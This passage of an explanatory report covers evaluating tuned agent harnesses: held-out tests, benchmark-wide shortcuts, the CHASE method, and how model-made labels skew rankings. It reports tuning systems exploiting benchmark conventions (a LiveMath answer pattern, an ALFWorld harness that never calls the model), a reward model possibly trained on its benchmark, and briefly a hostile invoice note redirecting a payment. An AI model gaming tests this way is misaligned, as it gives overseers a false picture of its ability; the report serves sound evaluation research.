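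Both sets of results show that scores on visible tasks are too optimistic. In most HarnessOpt-Bench searches, the submitted harness scored lower on the test than its search's best validation score, though Ursekar and colleagues point out that the test tasks may have been harder. In Evo-Bench, the held-out score was below the average best-so-far validation score for all nine tuning models, by up to 7.8 points. Part of that gap arises because Evo-Bench tests the last version of the harness, which isn't always the best.

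Still, tuning did improve performance on new tasks. The next table shows pass rates on HarnessOpt-Bench's held-out tasks. These are converted from the benchmark's own measure, which is how much of the gap to a perfect score tuning closed. The tuned column uses the best average among the tuning systems, so it slightly overstates the benefit of tuning.

| Task set | Starting harness | Best tuned | Best ready-made |
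|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA (documents) | 34% | 76% | 73% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 46% | 72% | 70% |
| Terminal-Bench | 24% | 46% | 61% |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 0% | 49% | 51% |

Ursekar and colleagues deliberately chose weak starting harnesses, and the one for GAIA didn't work at all. The large gains on new tasks therefore show that a model can build a decent harness from a poor one. In three of the four cases, the resulting harness performed about as well as the best ready-made one, but on Terminal-Bench it performed much worse. A firm with a crude harness might do just as well by installing an existing one, and could try that before paying for a search for a better one.

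Evo-Bench's results also depend on the starting point. Tuning by GPT-5.6 Sol raised the overall score from 29.7 to 46.3, mostly because the original harness lacked the web tools that search tasks need. On office work, tuning by the nine models had effects ranging from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 3.3. With 128 office tasks and one run, any of those changes could be due to chance. But the model inside the harness was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which already scored 38.4 on office work. When Huang and colleagues repeated the tuning with the weaker Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the office score rose from 14.2 to as much as 34.0. Tuning can evidently help with office work if the model struggles in the original harness.

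### Evidence from legal work

The best test on professional deliverables uses the Legal Agent Benchmark from Harvey, a legal AI company. Each task gives an agent a folder of contracts, emails or spreadsheets and asks for a document such as a memo or a marked-up draft. A model judge checks the document against a long list of criteria. Hugging Face's *Don't Train the Model, Evolve the Harness* (2026) describes running the Meta-Harness search loop on 24 of the 1,251 public tasks, one from each practice area, and holding out another 100.

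Claude Opus 4.8 edited the harness and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did the legal work. The share of criteria passed rose from 63.1% to 83.3% on the 24 development tasks and from 63.4% to 80.1% on the 100 held-out tasks, so about five-sixths of the gain carried over. The held-out gain of 16.7 points is too large to be explained by the choice of tasks. Even if the gains on individual tasks had a standard deviation of 40 points, the average over 100 tasks would have a standard error of only 4 points.

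The number of held-out tasks that met every criterion rose from 0 to 5 out of 100. Those five tasks are much weaker evidence, and a client would still have to fix the other 95 documents.

Hugging Face attributes most of the later gains to better file handling. The model often wrote a sound analysis but saved it under the wrong name or in a folder the judge didn't read. A check that put the document in the right place raised the development score from 72.8% to 79.2%. Every task has the same filing rule, so the fix also works on held-out tasks, but a lawyer could have opened the misplaced file without it. A lawyer would benefit more from another proposed fix, which puts long documents back together when the model writes them in pieces and each piece overwrites the last. It raised one compliance manual's score from 46.5% to 92.1%.

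The loop kept an edit only if it raised the average score over three attempts per task by at least one point. Hugging Face put the noise in such an average at about 0.8 points. The difference between two averages is noisier than either, so an edit with no real effect would pass about one time in five. Over 22 rounds, the loop could have kept several such edits, which is why the held-out result matters much more than the development score.

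An earlier version of the harness also improved a related model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, by 14.4 points, but improved Nemotron-3 Ultra, from another developer, by only 0.4. A repair for broken tool calls also worked for Nemotron, but the written instructions tuned for DeepSeek made Nemotron worse at tasks it could already finish. A firm that changes models should expect to keep its technical repairs and retest its prompts.

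Harvey's own result on the same benchmark is harder to interpret because Harvey measured it on the tasks it used for tuning. Tuning raised the average score on 12 tasks from 40.8% to 87.7% in what Harvey calls a small-scale experiment, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey Drives Legal Agent Learning Via ‘Harness Engineering’* (2026).

Geng and Liu (2026), in *Parthenon Law*, try to prevent overfitting by restricting what the editing agent can see. It gets file names, rough counts of tool use, and reasons for failure with names and case facts removed, but never the grading criteria. The edits it proposes must not depend on the case. Their harness raised the share of criteria passed by 7.4 to 13.8 points, but they report results for the full set of public tasks, apparently including those the agent learnt from. The harness also contains 1,251 written procedures, the same as the number of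 public tasks, which suggests one for each. Hiding the answers makes copying harder, but it doesn't show how well the harness would work on cases that weren't used to build it.

### Rules for a held-out set

Keeping held-out tasks out of tuning also means hiding their labels and per-task results. Telling a coding agent not to look is weak protection, because it may come across the files while searching for something else. Hugging Face's loop discards any round in which the agent opened the test tasks. Ursekar and colleagues go further and keep the tasks on a separate server that the agent cannot read. For a public benchmark, an outside evaluator can keep the test tasks hidden. Vals AI (2026), for example, publishes Legal Agent Benchmark scores from a test set separate from the public tasks.

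The firm should run the old and new harnesses on the held-out invoices only once. If the result is disappointing and the engineers go back to tuning, those invoices have become validation data, even if nobody looked at them. Suppose the firm tests five equally good routers on 400 held-out invoices and reports the best. At 90% agreement the standard error is 1.5 points, so the winner could look up to 1.7 points better than it is. It helps to decide on the number of tests in advance and to record every one. The firm receives new invoices every week, so it can replace the held-out set after each major release.

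The size of the set depends on the smallest gain worth finding. If both harnesses run on the same tasks, what matters is how many tasks change from pass to fail or from fail to pass. To detect a real gain four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, the firm needs roughly

number of tasks = 8 × share of tasks that change ÷ gain²

with the share and the gain written as fractions.

| Gain to detect | 10% of tasks change | 20% of tasks change |
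|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 80 | 160 |
| 5 points | 320 | 640 |
| 3 points | 890 | 1,780 |
| 2 points | 2,000 | 4,000 |

Running each task several times reduces chance changes in the outcomes, so the firm can use somewhat fewer tasks, but repeated runs can't make up for a set too small to represent the firm's suppliers. With 400 held-out invoices, one run of each harness and 10% of outcomes changing between harnesses, the smallest gain the firm could reliably detect is about 4.5 points. Its month of edits raised agreement on the tuning invoices by 4 points, so the held-out test might miss the gain even if all of it carried over to new invoices.

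## What held-out tasks miss: shortcuts shared by the whole benchmark

Suppose staff at the invoice firm scanned disputed invoices by hand and saved the rest from emails. The scans have file names such as "scan_0231", and the largest model labelled most of them "query". An optimiser that reads the tuning invoices may notice this pattern and add a rule that sends every scan to accounts. Agreement would rise about equally on the tuning invoices and the 400 held-out ones, because staff named both sets of files the same way. But the rule would be useless on next week's invoices, which arrive before anyone has disputed them.

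Such a rule is a benchmark-wide shortcut, a habit that raises scores by exploiting a convention shared by all tasks of a benchmark, held-out ones included. A task-specific shortcut exploits a single task, for example by opening a known document whenever one particular question comes up. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Genius*, use a subtraction to explain why a held-out split catches only task-specific shortcuts:

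excess gain = gain on the tuning tasks − gain on the held-out tasks

A rule about one question helps on the tuning tasks but not on new ones, so the excess is positive. The scan rule improves results on both sets by about the same amount, so the excess stays near zero. The 34 held-out tasks that Wang and colleagues used could therefore expose rules written for particular tasks, but not a shortcut that worked across all of Terminal-Bench.

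### Conventions that harnesses can exploit

The full OfficeQA benchmark has 246 questions about US Treasury Bulletins, 133 hard ones from *OfficeQA Pro* (2026) and 113 easier ones. Reading units correctly matters because 58.1% of the questions mention a scale such as millions. The bulletins usually state the unit in a line such as "In millions of dollars", and for 95.2% of these statements, the next line of text begins a table. A harness could have the model look for units only in the line above a table. Held-out questions wouldn't expose this shortcut because they use the same 697 documents.

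The habit would sometimes fail even there, because Zhu and colleagues found a unit statement directly above only 67.6% of the tables. Notes below a table can matter too. One table from April 1980 has its unit above it and a note below explaining that the trust-fund totals exclude certain payments. Zhu and colleagues suspect that one of their tuned harnesses relied on the usual position of units and notes, but didn't prove it.

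LiveMath, a multiple-choice test of research-level mathematics, provides firmer evidence. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu et al., 2026) reports that 21 of LiveMath's 35 tuning questions had an option saying that another option was correct but that a stronger result could be proved. That option was the right answer all 21 times. Three tuning methods, including Meta-Harness and Agentic Harness Engineering, independently found the pattern. A small model with a tuned harness correctly answered all 53 test questions that had such an option, but only 22 of the other 71. Its overall held-out score of 60% would have looked respectable.

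In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the tuned harness for the smallest model was a 503-line program that never called the model. It contained a list of where 47 kinds of object are usually found. The tuned harnesses scored almost perfectly on the test games, although Ding and colleagues had kept several types of chore out of the tuning set. They suspect that Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote the harnesses, already knew the benchmark.

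Ding and colleagues have an agent look for shortcuts in the harness, disable them and measure how far the score drops, with a person reviewing its work. This method catches only the shortcuts that the agent or the reviewer recognises. Zhu and colleagues change the benchmark instead of the harness.

### How CHASE works

Their method is called CHASE, short for Counterfactual Harness Search and Evolution. One agent, the Proposer, edits the harness in a loop much like that of Meta-Harness. A second agent, the Challenger, edits the protocol. On OfficeQA, GPT-5.6 Sol filled both roles and was also the model inside the harness. A full round went like this:

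1. The Proposer reads scores and traces from 49 tuning questions and writes three new harnesses. The highest-scoring harness that meets the current constraints goes forward.
2. The Challenger studies that harness on another 49 questions and proposes eight protocol changes that might wipe out its gain, such as a new format for search results.
3. A program rejects any change that alters the questions, answers, document contents, tools, budgets or scoring. The change also can't depend on particular questions, and the program must be able to repeat it exactly.
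4. CHASE tries two of the remaining changes on the Challenger's questions and picks the more damaging one.
5. It tests that change again on 24 fresh questions, because the worse-looking of two changes may owe some of its effect to luck.
6. If the harness loses at least 7.5 points of its gain on the fresh questions, the change joins a permanent archive. From then on, no harness may lose more than 5 points of gain under any archived change.

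CHASE ran three rounds on OfficeQA. In the second, none of the tuned harnesses met the constraints, so CHASE went back to the untouched one and skipped steps 2 to 6. At the end, it selected the best-scoring harness that met every constraint and tested that harness once on 76 sealed questions.

The checks in step 3 depend on someone having defined the task. Shahriyar, Barton and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with payments in *What Counts as the Same Task?* A hostile note in an invoice, telling the agent to pay someone else, leaves the task unchanged because the correct payee is the same. Changing the payee in the trusted record makes it a different task. The paper applies three written specifications to 192 changed cases. The strictest allowed one payment route and accepted 64 cases. The next also allowed a backup route and accepted 80. The loosest, which was deliberately wrong, ignored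 who received the money and accepted 128.

### Gain, surviving gain and destroyed gain

A new format can make a task harder for any harness. *ToolRobustBench* (2026), for example, reports that agents lose much of their accuracy when the output of their tools is altered. CHASE therefore compares the tuned harness with the untouched one under both protocols:

gain = tuned score − untouched score, on the released benchmark

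surviving gain = tuned score − untouched score, after the protocol change

destroyed gain = gain − surviving gain

Suppose the firm's untouched router scores 80% and its tuned router 90%. After the firm renames all the files, they score 76% and 79%. Tuning added 10 points before the renaming and 3 after it, so the destroyed gain is 7 points. The tuned router's score fell by 11 points, but 4 of those don't count because the untouched router lost them too. Destroyed gain is negative if tuning helps more after the change than before.

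Zhu and colleagues prove three guarantees. The first limits how much gain a harness would lose on an ideal benchmark with no shortcuts. It assumes that some combination of the archived changes would produce that benchmark, that the sealed tasks are independent random draws, and that nobody opened them before the harness and the archive were final. The limit is looser if changes do more damage together than separately. The second guarantee is that the Challenger will eventually run out of changes to confirm, if harnesses can respond to protocol changes in only a limited number of clearly different ways. The third is that if the damage isn't confirmed in a round, no permitted change would destroy much of the gain. This assumes that both agents found the best possible edit on their questions, but in practice the Challenger made eight proposals and CHASE ran two.

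The guarantees are also too loose to be useful with only 76 questions. For two protocols at 95% confidence, the first guarantee allows for 68 percentage points of sampling error. Reducing that to 5 points would take about 14,000 questions. The evidence for CHASE therefore has to come from the experiments.

### Syn-Ledger, where the shortcuts are known

Zhu and colleagues built Syn-Ledger, a set of 320 arithmetic tasks, so they could remove its shortcuts completely. Each task has twelve ledger documents, two of which contain the necessary figures. In the released version, those two tend to have short file names, sit in shallow folders and appear early in search results, among other clues. In the neutral version, none of these features helps identify them.

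The main comparison is with *HarnessEvolve* (2026), a tuning method that learns from verified correct runs and uses held-out validation to choose a harness. Zhu and colleagues ran it for 3 passes through the tuning tasks instead of 20. The table gives scores on 208 sealed tasks, with 95% intervals.

| Harness | As released | Shortcuts removed |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 81.89% (77.72–85.74) | 15.22% (11.70–18.91) |
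| HarnessEvolve | 93.59% (90.38–96.31) | 18.27% (14.42–22.44) |
| CHASE | 87.18% (83.33–90.71) | 38.30% (32.69–43.91) |

HarnessEvolve gained 11.7 points on the released tasks, all of which were held out, but only 3.0 points when the shortcuts were removed (interval −1.4 to 7.7). Removing the shortcuts therefore cut the gain by 8.7 points (interval 2.4 to 14.9), a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance. This is the paper's clearest evidence that a harness can pass an ordinary held-out test largely because of conventions in the benchmark.

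The untouched harness lost 67 points, which tuning can't explain. The model was probably following the same clues without being told to. The neutral version may also be harder because the necessary figures more often appear late in the search results or in the second part of a file, and the agent has only twelve tool calls.

CHASE's gain rose from 5.3 points on the released version to 23.1 on the neutral one, which lacks the shortcuts, but much of that rise reflects the extra room for improvement. The untouched score was 82% on the released version and 15% on the neutral one, leaving 18 and 85 points to gain. CHASE closed 29% of that gap on the released version and 27% on the neutral one, so by this measure its improvement carried over almost completely. HarnessEvolve closed 65% on the released version but only 4% on the neutral one.

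Zhu and colleagues also tuned a harness by choosing candidates directly on the neutral version. It scored 32.69% on that version, 5.6 points below CHASE (interval 1.3 to 9.9). Choosing candidates on the neutral version should have given this method an advantage, although it also had to follow fixed restrictions on its edits. The intervals come from resampling the tasks, so they don't show how much the scores would change if each method tuned its harness again.

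### OfficeQA, where a gain became a loss

In the first OfficeQA round, the Proposer's harness gained 8.16 points on the tuning questions. It broadened the search and gave the model instructions about units and precision. The Challenger guessed that the harness relied on the usual position of units and notes, and proposed gathering them in front of each table. With that change, the harness scored 5.10 points below the unmodified harness. On the 24 fresh questions, the change reduced the gain by 14 points.

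However, the change that ran moved the text of each search result from a field called "text" to a nested field for table context, and left the units and notes in place. Zhu and colleagues later tested a version that also moved the units and notes. The first-round harness scored the same under both versions, with an interval of about 4 points either way. So its gain depended on the format of the search results, and there is no evidence that it depended on where the units were.

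The 5-point limit then led to an odd choice. These are the gains on the tuning questions:

| Harness | As released | After the change | Destroyed | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 8.16 | −5.10 | 13.27 | No |
| Round 2, structural edits | 15.31 | 9.18 | 6.12 | No |
| Round 3, final choice | 4.08 | 0.00 | 4.08 | Yes |

The second-round harness beat the final choice by at least 9 points in both formats, but CHASE rejected it for losing 6 points of gain. The final choice lost its entire gain but passed because that gain was smaller. The two losses differ by only two of 98 attempts (49 questions, run twice each). A firm would do better to set a minimum for the gain that remains after a format change.

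The differences on the 76 sealed questions are slight. On the questions as released, the untouched harness scored 67.98%, HarnessEvolve 69.30% and CHASE 68.86%. After the format change, they scored 64.47%, 67.11% and 67.98%. CHASE's lead over HarnessEvolve in the new format is 0.9 points, with an interval from −4.4 to 5.7. HarnessEvolve's gain over the untouched harness grew from 1.3 to 2.6 points, so this test provides no evidence that HarnessEvolve relied on the old format.

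### Coding tasks and company filings

For coding, Zhu and colleagues used 21 sealed tasks from the hardest part of Dan, Da and colleagues' *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026). Its makers had already closed some shortcuts by changing the protocol, for example by cutting off network access so that agents can't download the published fix. The Challenger's confirmed change put tags around the description of the problem and reversed the order of the fields in tool output. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the harness and five attempts per task, the numbers of successes out of 105 were:

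| Harness | As released | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 59 | 60 |
| HarnessEvolve | 68 | 64 |
| CHASE | 71 | 71 |

HarnessEvolve's gain fell from 8.57 points to 3.81. HarnessEvolve passed four fewer attempts and the untouched harness passed one more, a difference of five that could easily be chance. The intervals are wide, such as 49% to 80% for HarnessEvolve's released score. CHASE's gain of 11.43 points is better supported (interval 1.90 to 22.86), and it fell only to 10.48. The intervals for CHASE's lead over HarnessEvolve include zero.

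FinanceBench asks questions about company filings. Its confirmed change added a field to every search result giving a line offset of −10, but left the text and line numbers the same. On 45 sealed questions, CHASE scored 78.22% as released and 76.44% with the extra field, less than 2 points above the untouched harness both times. Meta-Harness's chosen harness beat the untouched one by 3.3 points on 30 tuning questions but lost to it by 9.8 points on the sealed ones (interval 2.7 to 16.9). This was ordinary overfitting, and a held-out split was enough to detect it without any change of protocol.

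The design of these comparisons also favours CHASE. The Challenger found each archived change by attacking one of CHASE's earlier harnesses, and the Proposer then had a chance to adapt to it. HarnessEvolve was not exposed to these changes until the final test. Using new questions doesn't remove this advantage, because the changes themselves aren't new to CHASE.

Zhu and colleagues did test one change that the search had never used, reversing the order of table columns. With the columns reversed, CHASE's final OfficeQA harness and the unmodified harness both scored 67.11%. CHASE's harness stayed within the 5-point limit, but it lost its entire gain, which had been only 0.9 points on the released benchmark.

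### When relying on a format is part of the job

A harness should adapt to the work it will do. If the firm's accounting software always stores the purchase order number in the same field, a router can legitimately rely on that field. Renaming the field would break the router and erase its gain, but the failure wouldn't be evidence of cheating.

Zhu and colleagues accept this and distinguish information that a task requires from regularities that happen to hold in one release. They say evaluators can exclude any part of the protocol that the real system guarantees. A model takes a shortcut if it picks option C because correct answers are often there, but not if it writes "Answer: C" so that the scorer can read it.

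The OfficeQA case is hard to classify by this rule. The change altered the names and nesting of fields in search results. If a company's search tool guarantees those fields, it was reasonable for the first-round harness to depend on them, and its 8-point gain may have been useful. If the company plans to replace the tool next year, the same result is a valuable warning. The FinanceBench change is debatable too, since relying on a line offset reported by the harness's own tool isn't obviously a shortcut.

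So before it starts testing, the firm has to decide what may change. It might guarantee that the field names in its accounting software will stay the same, and allow changes to file names, folder order and the layout of scanned pages. It could then run both routers on the same held-out invoices before and after each change. This test needs more invoices than an ordinary comparison, because destroyed gain is the difference between two gains and each has its own error. Under the earlier assumptions, the smallest gain the firm could reliably detect with 400 invoices is about 4.5 points. The smallest destroyed gain it could reliably detect is about 6.4 points, if the errors are independent.

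On OfficeQA, CHASE's full search used 689 million tokens for tuning and selection, 2.4 times as many as HarnessCompass, the method its Proposer is based on. Testing a finished harness under an archived change takes far fewer tokens, since it requires one more run through the test set. The original benchmark doesn't change, so old scores remain comparable.

### What a separate corpus adds

A Challenger can only test the conventions it identifies. A different collection of documents changes many at once, including some that nobody has noticed. Databricks' *Introducing OfficeQA Pro V2* describes a benchmark built to use such a collection, after progress on OfficeQA left it unclear whether systems were improving in general or only on one corpus. It has 90 questions about federal accounts from 1793 to 2024, which fill about 120,000 pages. A financial item's name, position, table layout and unit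 can all change over the years.

Zhu and colleagues ran their finished OfficeQA harnesses on it without further tuning. CHASE scored 30.37%, the untouched harness 27.04% and HarnessEvolve 24.07%. HarnessEvolve had the highest released score on the original sealed questions but the lowest of the five harnesses here. CHASE beat HarnessEvolve by 6.3 points (interval 0.4 to 12.6). This is the best evidence for CHASE outside Syn-Ledger, because the Challenger had no part in choosing the documents. But CHASE beat the untouched harness by only 3.3 points (interval −1.5 to 8.5), so tuning may not have helped.

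The new questions are harder, so the untouched harness's fall from about 68% to 27% doesn't show that it lost shortcuts. They draw on 6.7 documents on average, compared with about 2 for the hard questions in the original set, and old typefaces and fold-out tables make the pages harder to read. Testing on a separate corpus also doesn't show which convention a harness depended on, and some conventions remain in place. Both sets consist of Treasury records, and if the search tool returns results in the same format for both, a harness that depends on that format can still do well.

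A better harness can greatly raise accuracy on unfamiliar documents. Databricks reports that its product Genie raised accuracy by an average of 24 points over the model vendors' harnesses, partly by first converting the documents into a more readable form. Databricks also made the benchmark, so an outside test would be more convincing.

The invoice firm could get a separate set of invoices from a newly acquired subsidiary that uses different accounting software, or from suppliers it has never dealt with. If the tuned router still beats the old one on those invoices, that is much better evidence than a win on the firm's 400 held-out invoices. If the advantage disappears, changing file names, folder order and page layout one at a time on the original invoices may show why.

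## Whether strong-model labels rank systems correctly, and how they drift

If the tuned router keeps its lead on the subsidiary's invoices, it has probably learnt more than the firm's file names. But if the largest model labelled those invoices too, the lead may come from repeating that model's mistakes. How much this distorts the ranking depends on how often the largest model and each system make mistakes, and how often they make them on the same invoices.

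### What goes into an agreement score

Call the labeller's error rate e(L), the candidate system's error rate e(C), and the share of items that both get wrong *s*. With two possible answers, the candidate agrees with the labeller when both are right or both are wrong. Both are right on 1 − e(L) − e(C) + *s* of the items, where the *s* makes up for subtracting the shared errors twice. Both are wrong on *s*, and with only one wrong answer available they agree there too. Together, that gives

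agreement = 1 − e(L) − e(C) + 2*s*

Suppose the largest model mislabels 200 (10%) of the firm's 2,000 invoices. Candidate A misroutes 100 invoices, and its errors are independent of the labeller's, so only about 10 of those invoices are also mislabelled. Candidate B misroutes 240, of which 160 are also mislabelled, perhaps because both models miss the same field in the supplier's record.

| System | Errors | Shared with labeller | True accuracy | Agreement score |
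|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 5% | 0.5% | 95% | 86% |
| Candidate B | 12% | 8% | 88% | 94% |
| A perfect system | 0% | 0% | 100% | 90% |
| The labeller itself | 10% | 10% | 90% | 100% |

The firm would pick B, which makes more than twice as many mistakes as A. If the firm also tested the labelling model, and that model repeated its own answers, it would rank first with a perfect score.

If 90% of the labels are correct, a perfect system scores only 90%, because it loses a point wherever the labeller is wrong. The same ceiling applies to human labels. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024) argues that nobody can measure a search engine that is better than the labels, whoever made them. A score above 90% is a warning sign, because a system can score that high only if it shares more than half of its errors with the labeller. Each shared error raises the score by as much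 as an unshared error lowers it.

The firm sees the agreement scores but not the shared errors. Even if it knew that the labeller errs on 10% of invoices, A's true accuracy could be anywhere from 76% to 96% given its score of 86%, and B's could be anywhere from 84% to 96% given its score of 94%.

With more than two answers, two systems can both be wrong and still disagree. If *m* is the share of jointly wrong items on which they give the same wrong answer, the formula becomes

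agreement = 1 − e(L) − e(C) + (1 + *m*)*s*

If the firm sorted invoices into five queues and B gave the same wrong answer as the labeller on half of the invoices they both got wrong, B would score 90% instead of 94%, still ahead of A.

In practice, *m* is much higher than chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on HELM (33% by chance) and 42% of the time on Hugging Face's leaderboard (13% by chance). *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reported 87% on a test of Colombian law. Extra answer options therefore reduce the distortion but don't remove it.

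### When the ranking reverses

Suppose A is more accurate than B. With two possible answers, B still gets the higher agreement score if

2 × [*s*(B) − *s*(A)] > e(B) − e(A)

For the worse system to rank higher, the difference in shared errors has to exceed half the difference in error rates. In the invoice example, the difference in shared errors is 7.5 points, and 3.5 would have been enough. Systems with similar error rates switch ranks much more easily. When two routers err on 5% and 6% of 2,000 invoices, the worse one ranks higher if it shares 11 more errors with the labeller than the better one does.

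The ERI engineering benchmark paper argues that wrong labels affect all models equally and so leave the ranking intact. This assumes that *s*(A) equals *s*(B), which would make a reversal impossible. Independent errors also preserve the order if the labeller is right more than half the time, although they multiply every gap by 1 − 2e(L), which is 0.8 for the firm's labeller. For example, in a simulation in *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a safety benchmark covering several countries, flipping labels at random 1,000 times, at rates based on observed disagreement, left the rankings almost unchanged, with average correlations of 0.93 to 0.98. *XL-SafetyBench* notes that this doesn't rule out systematic bias, which is what matters for the ERI argument.

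Land and Bikel found a clear exception to the claim that wrong labels affect all systems equally. It came from reward models, which score answers during the training of other models. One leading reward model agreed with 78% of the wrong labels they detected, while its peers agreed with 38%. On a test with 5% wrong labels, that difference would give the model a 2-point advantage. They suspect that it was trained on the benchmark or overfitted to it.

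The effects of wrong labels on a model's score can also roughly cancel out. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) rescored image-recognition models after correcting a difficult test set. Adding the missing correct answers while still accepting the wrong ones raised the score of the best of 103 models by 8 points. Removing the wrong answers as well cut that gain to 1 point, because the model gained credit for 26% of the answers originally marked wrong but lost credit for 13% of those originally marked right. Models in the top ten moved by up to two places. A ranking can therefore change little even when many labels are wrong, but a small change in one model's score doesn't mean that few labels were wrong.

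### How many mistakes do models share?

Kim and colleagues also used the invoice firm's method, taking one model's answers as correct and scoring the other models against them. With each labeller, less accurate models scored above their true accuracy, especially those from the labeller's own developer, and more accurate models scored below it. This follows from the formula, since a candidate's agreement score minus its true accuracy equals (1 + *m*)*s* − e(L). A weak model fails most of the items that the labeller fails, so its score tends to exceed its true accuracy. A system with fewer than half the labeller's errors always scores below its true accuracy.

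That pattern narrows the gaps between scores without necessarily changing their order. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, report a case where the order reversed. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, to be correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, with known answers, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. The judge marked free-text answers from its own knowledge instead of writing labels first, so the agreement formula doesn't apply exactly.

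Weaker models tend to resemble a strong judge less, so similarity and accuracy are easy to confuse. Goel and colleagues therefore measure how far agreement exceeds what independent errors would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Candidate A's chance agreement with the labeller is 86%, the same as its score, so its similarity to the labeller is 0. Candidate B's chance agreement is 80.4%, which gives a similarity of 0.69. The full measure also uses the probabilities that models assign to each answer. Across nine judges and 39 models, similarity correlated with the judges' marks after controlling for accuracy, at 0.35 to 0.65 depending on the judge.

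Those models are old, but stronger ones seem to share more errors with each other. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better response in each of 400 pairs with trusted verdicts. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

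With those figures, the agreement formula gives the invoice firm misleading scores. If a labeller and a candidate each err on 8% of items and their errors correlate at 0.56, they share errors on about 4.8% of items. The candidate then scores 93.5%, while a perfect system would score 92%. An equally accurate candidate whose errors are independent of the labeller's would score 85%. Shared errors may well be rarer on invoices than on these pairs, but 8 points is a large gap between equally good systems, and even a smaller one could lead the firm to choose a worse system.

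### Families, and models trained on the labeller's output

Models can favor others from their own developer's family, so one precaution is to take the labels from a developer whose models aren't in the comparison. In *League of LLMs* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025), eight models set one another questions and graded the answers, and scores within the OpenAI family were 9 points higher than scores outside it. Only two developers had more than one model in that test, so it is weak evidence about families in general.

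It is less clear how much using a labeller from a different model family helps. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, found that errors correlated at 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. But Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference among leading models, with correlations of 0.40 between Gemini models and 0.42 between models from different providers. The correlation between leading models and small open ones was only 0.07. Using a labeller from another vendor may therefore remove some same-family bias, but that labeller may still favour other leading models over a small one that makes different mistakes.

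Two models can also be related through training data. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, trained small models on answers written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B, then had the three teachers judge the students in pairs. Their score measures by what percentage a teacher's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two teachers' win rates for that student. If a student's own teacher gives it a 60% win rate and the other teacher gives it 40%, the average is 50% and the excess is 20%. The average excess was 24% to 28% for GPT-4o and Gemini and 16% to 22% for Llama and Gemini, but close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama.

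So a shared training history doesn't always produce bias, and the size of any bias is hard to predict from the models' names. The firm should worry most if it builds a cheap router by training a small model on the largest model's answers. That router learns some of the labeller's mistakes, and the benchmark then marks them as correct.

Using several labellers helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference was the majority view of 100 people. If *n* models have an average error correlation of *r*, the number of independent votes they are worth is roughly

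effective votes = *n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

Nine models with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent models, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, and when they all gave the same answer, they were right only 90.9% of the time. A majority vote can also score lower than the best single model. On the Colombian law questions, the majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best model scored 90.5% alone.

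Shared errors often come from a cue that misleads many models in the same way. *Not in My Backyard* (Karr, Herbst and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with human labels on 1,698 texts about homelessness. All six models reported local opposition to housing projects too often. On 6.9% of the texts, at least three models reported opposition where the human labels showed none. Those texts were unusually likely to mention housing or contain a question mark, and some clearly favoured more housing. Similarly, a phrase such as "final notice" on an invoice could mislead a labeller and several routers, even if the payment is in order.

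### The same predictions against two sets of labels

The cleanest way to measure the effect of labels is to keep a system's answers fixed and change only the reference. *False Confidence* (Juni, Feragen and Parikh, 2026) did this with scans of the cervical spine (the neck). The system outlines bones and discs, and its Dice score measures how well those outlines overlap with the reference, from 0 to 1. On 76 scans, it scored 0.897 against expert outlines and 0.973 against outlines from another model.

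The two models had learnt partly from the same expert labels, so they resembled each other more than either resembled the experts. The dataset had the same problem, because a model trained on the expert labels had labelled the remaining scans.

Replacing expert labels with model-made ones also changed the results of fairness tests. Juni and colleagues ran 63 tests for differences in performance by sex, race and age. None was significant with the expert labels, but 11 were with the model-made labels, all for age. The age gap shrank from 2.7 points to 0.6, but scores within each age group varied only about a quarter as much as before, so the tests could detect the smaller gap.

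The 8-point inflation doesn't transfer to office work, because outlining a bone is a different task from routing an invoice. The labeller here was also a specialised model trained on some of the same expert labels as the system, not a large general one. But the mechanism still applies, since a router and a labeller can also have learnt from the same examples. The warning about significance applies too, because on 400 invoices B's agreement score of 94% has a standard error of 1.2 points and A's 86% has one of 1.7. B's score therefore looks more precise, even though more of it comes from copied mistakes.

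### Where model labels rank systems well

The best evidence for model labels comes from search engines, because search researchers have long compared rankings under different sets of labels. They usually report Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. *NormasTCU* (2026) used language models to label which documents were relevant to a set of Portuguese queries. The resulting rankings of 15 search systems had a tau of 0.79 to 0.87 with the reference ranking. If there were no ties, roughly 7 to 11 of the 105 pairs of systems were in the wrong order.

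*Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) did better with small programs that grade relevance. Their rankings of official entries from four years of a search evaluation had a tau of 0.87 to 0.91 with the rankings based on labels from NIST, the US standards agency. Tau was 0.93 to 0.94 when the method also used a few official labels. A simpler classifier scored every entry too high, yet in three of the four years its tau was only 0.06 to 0.09 below the best method's. A labeller can therefore inflate scores without making the ranking much worse.

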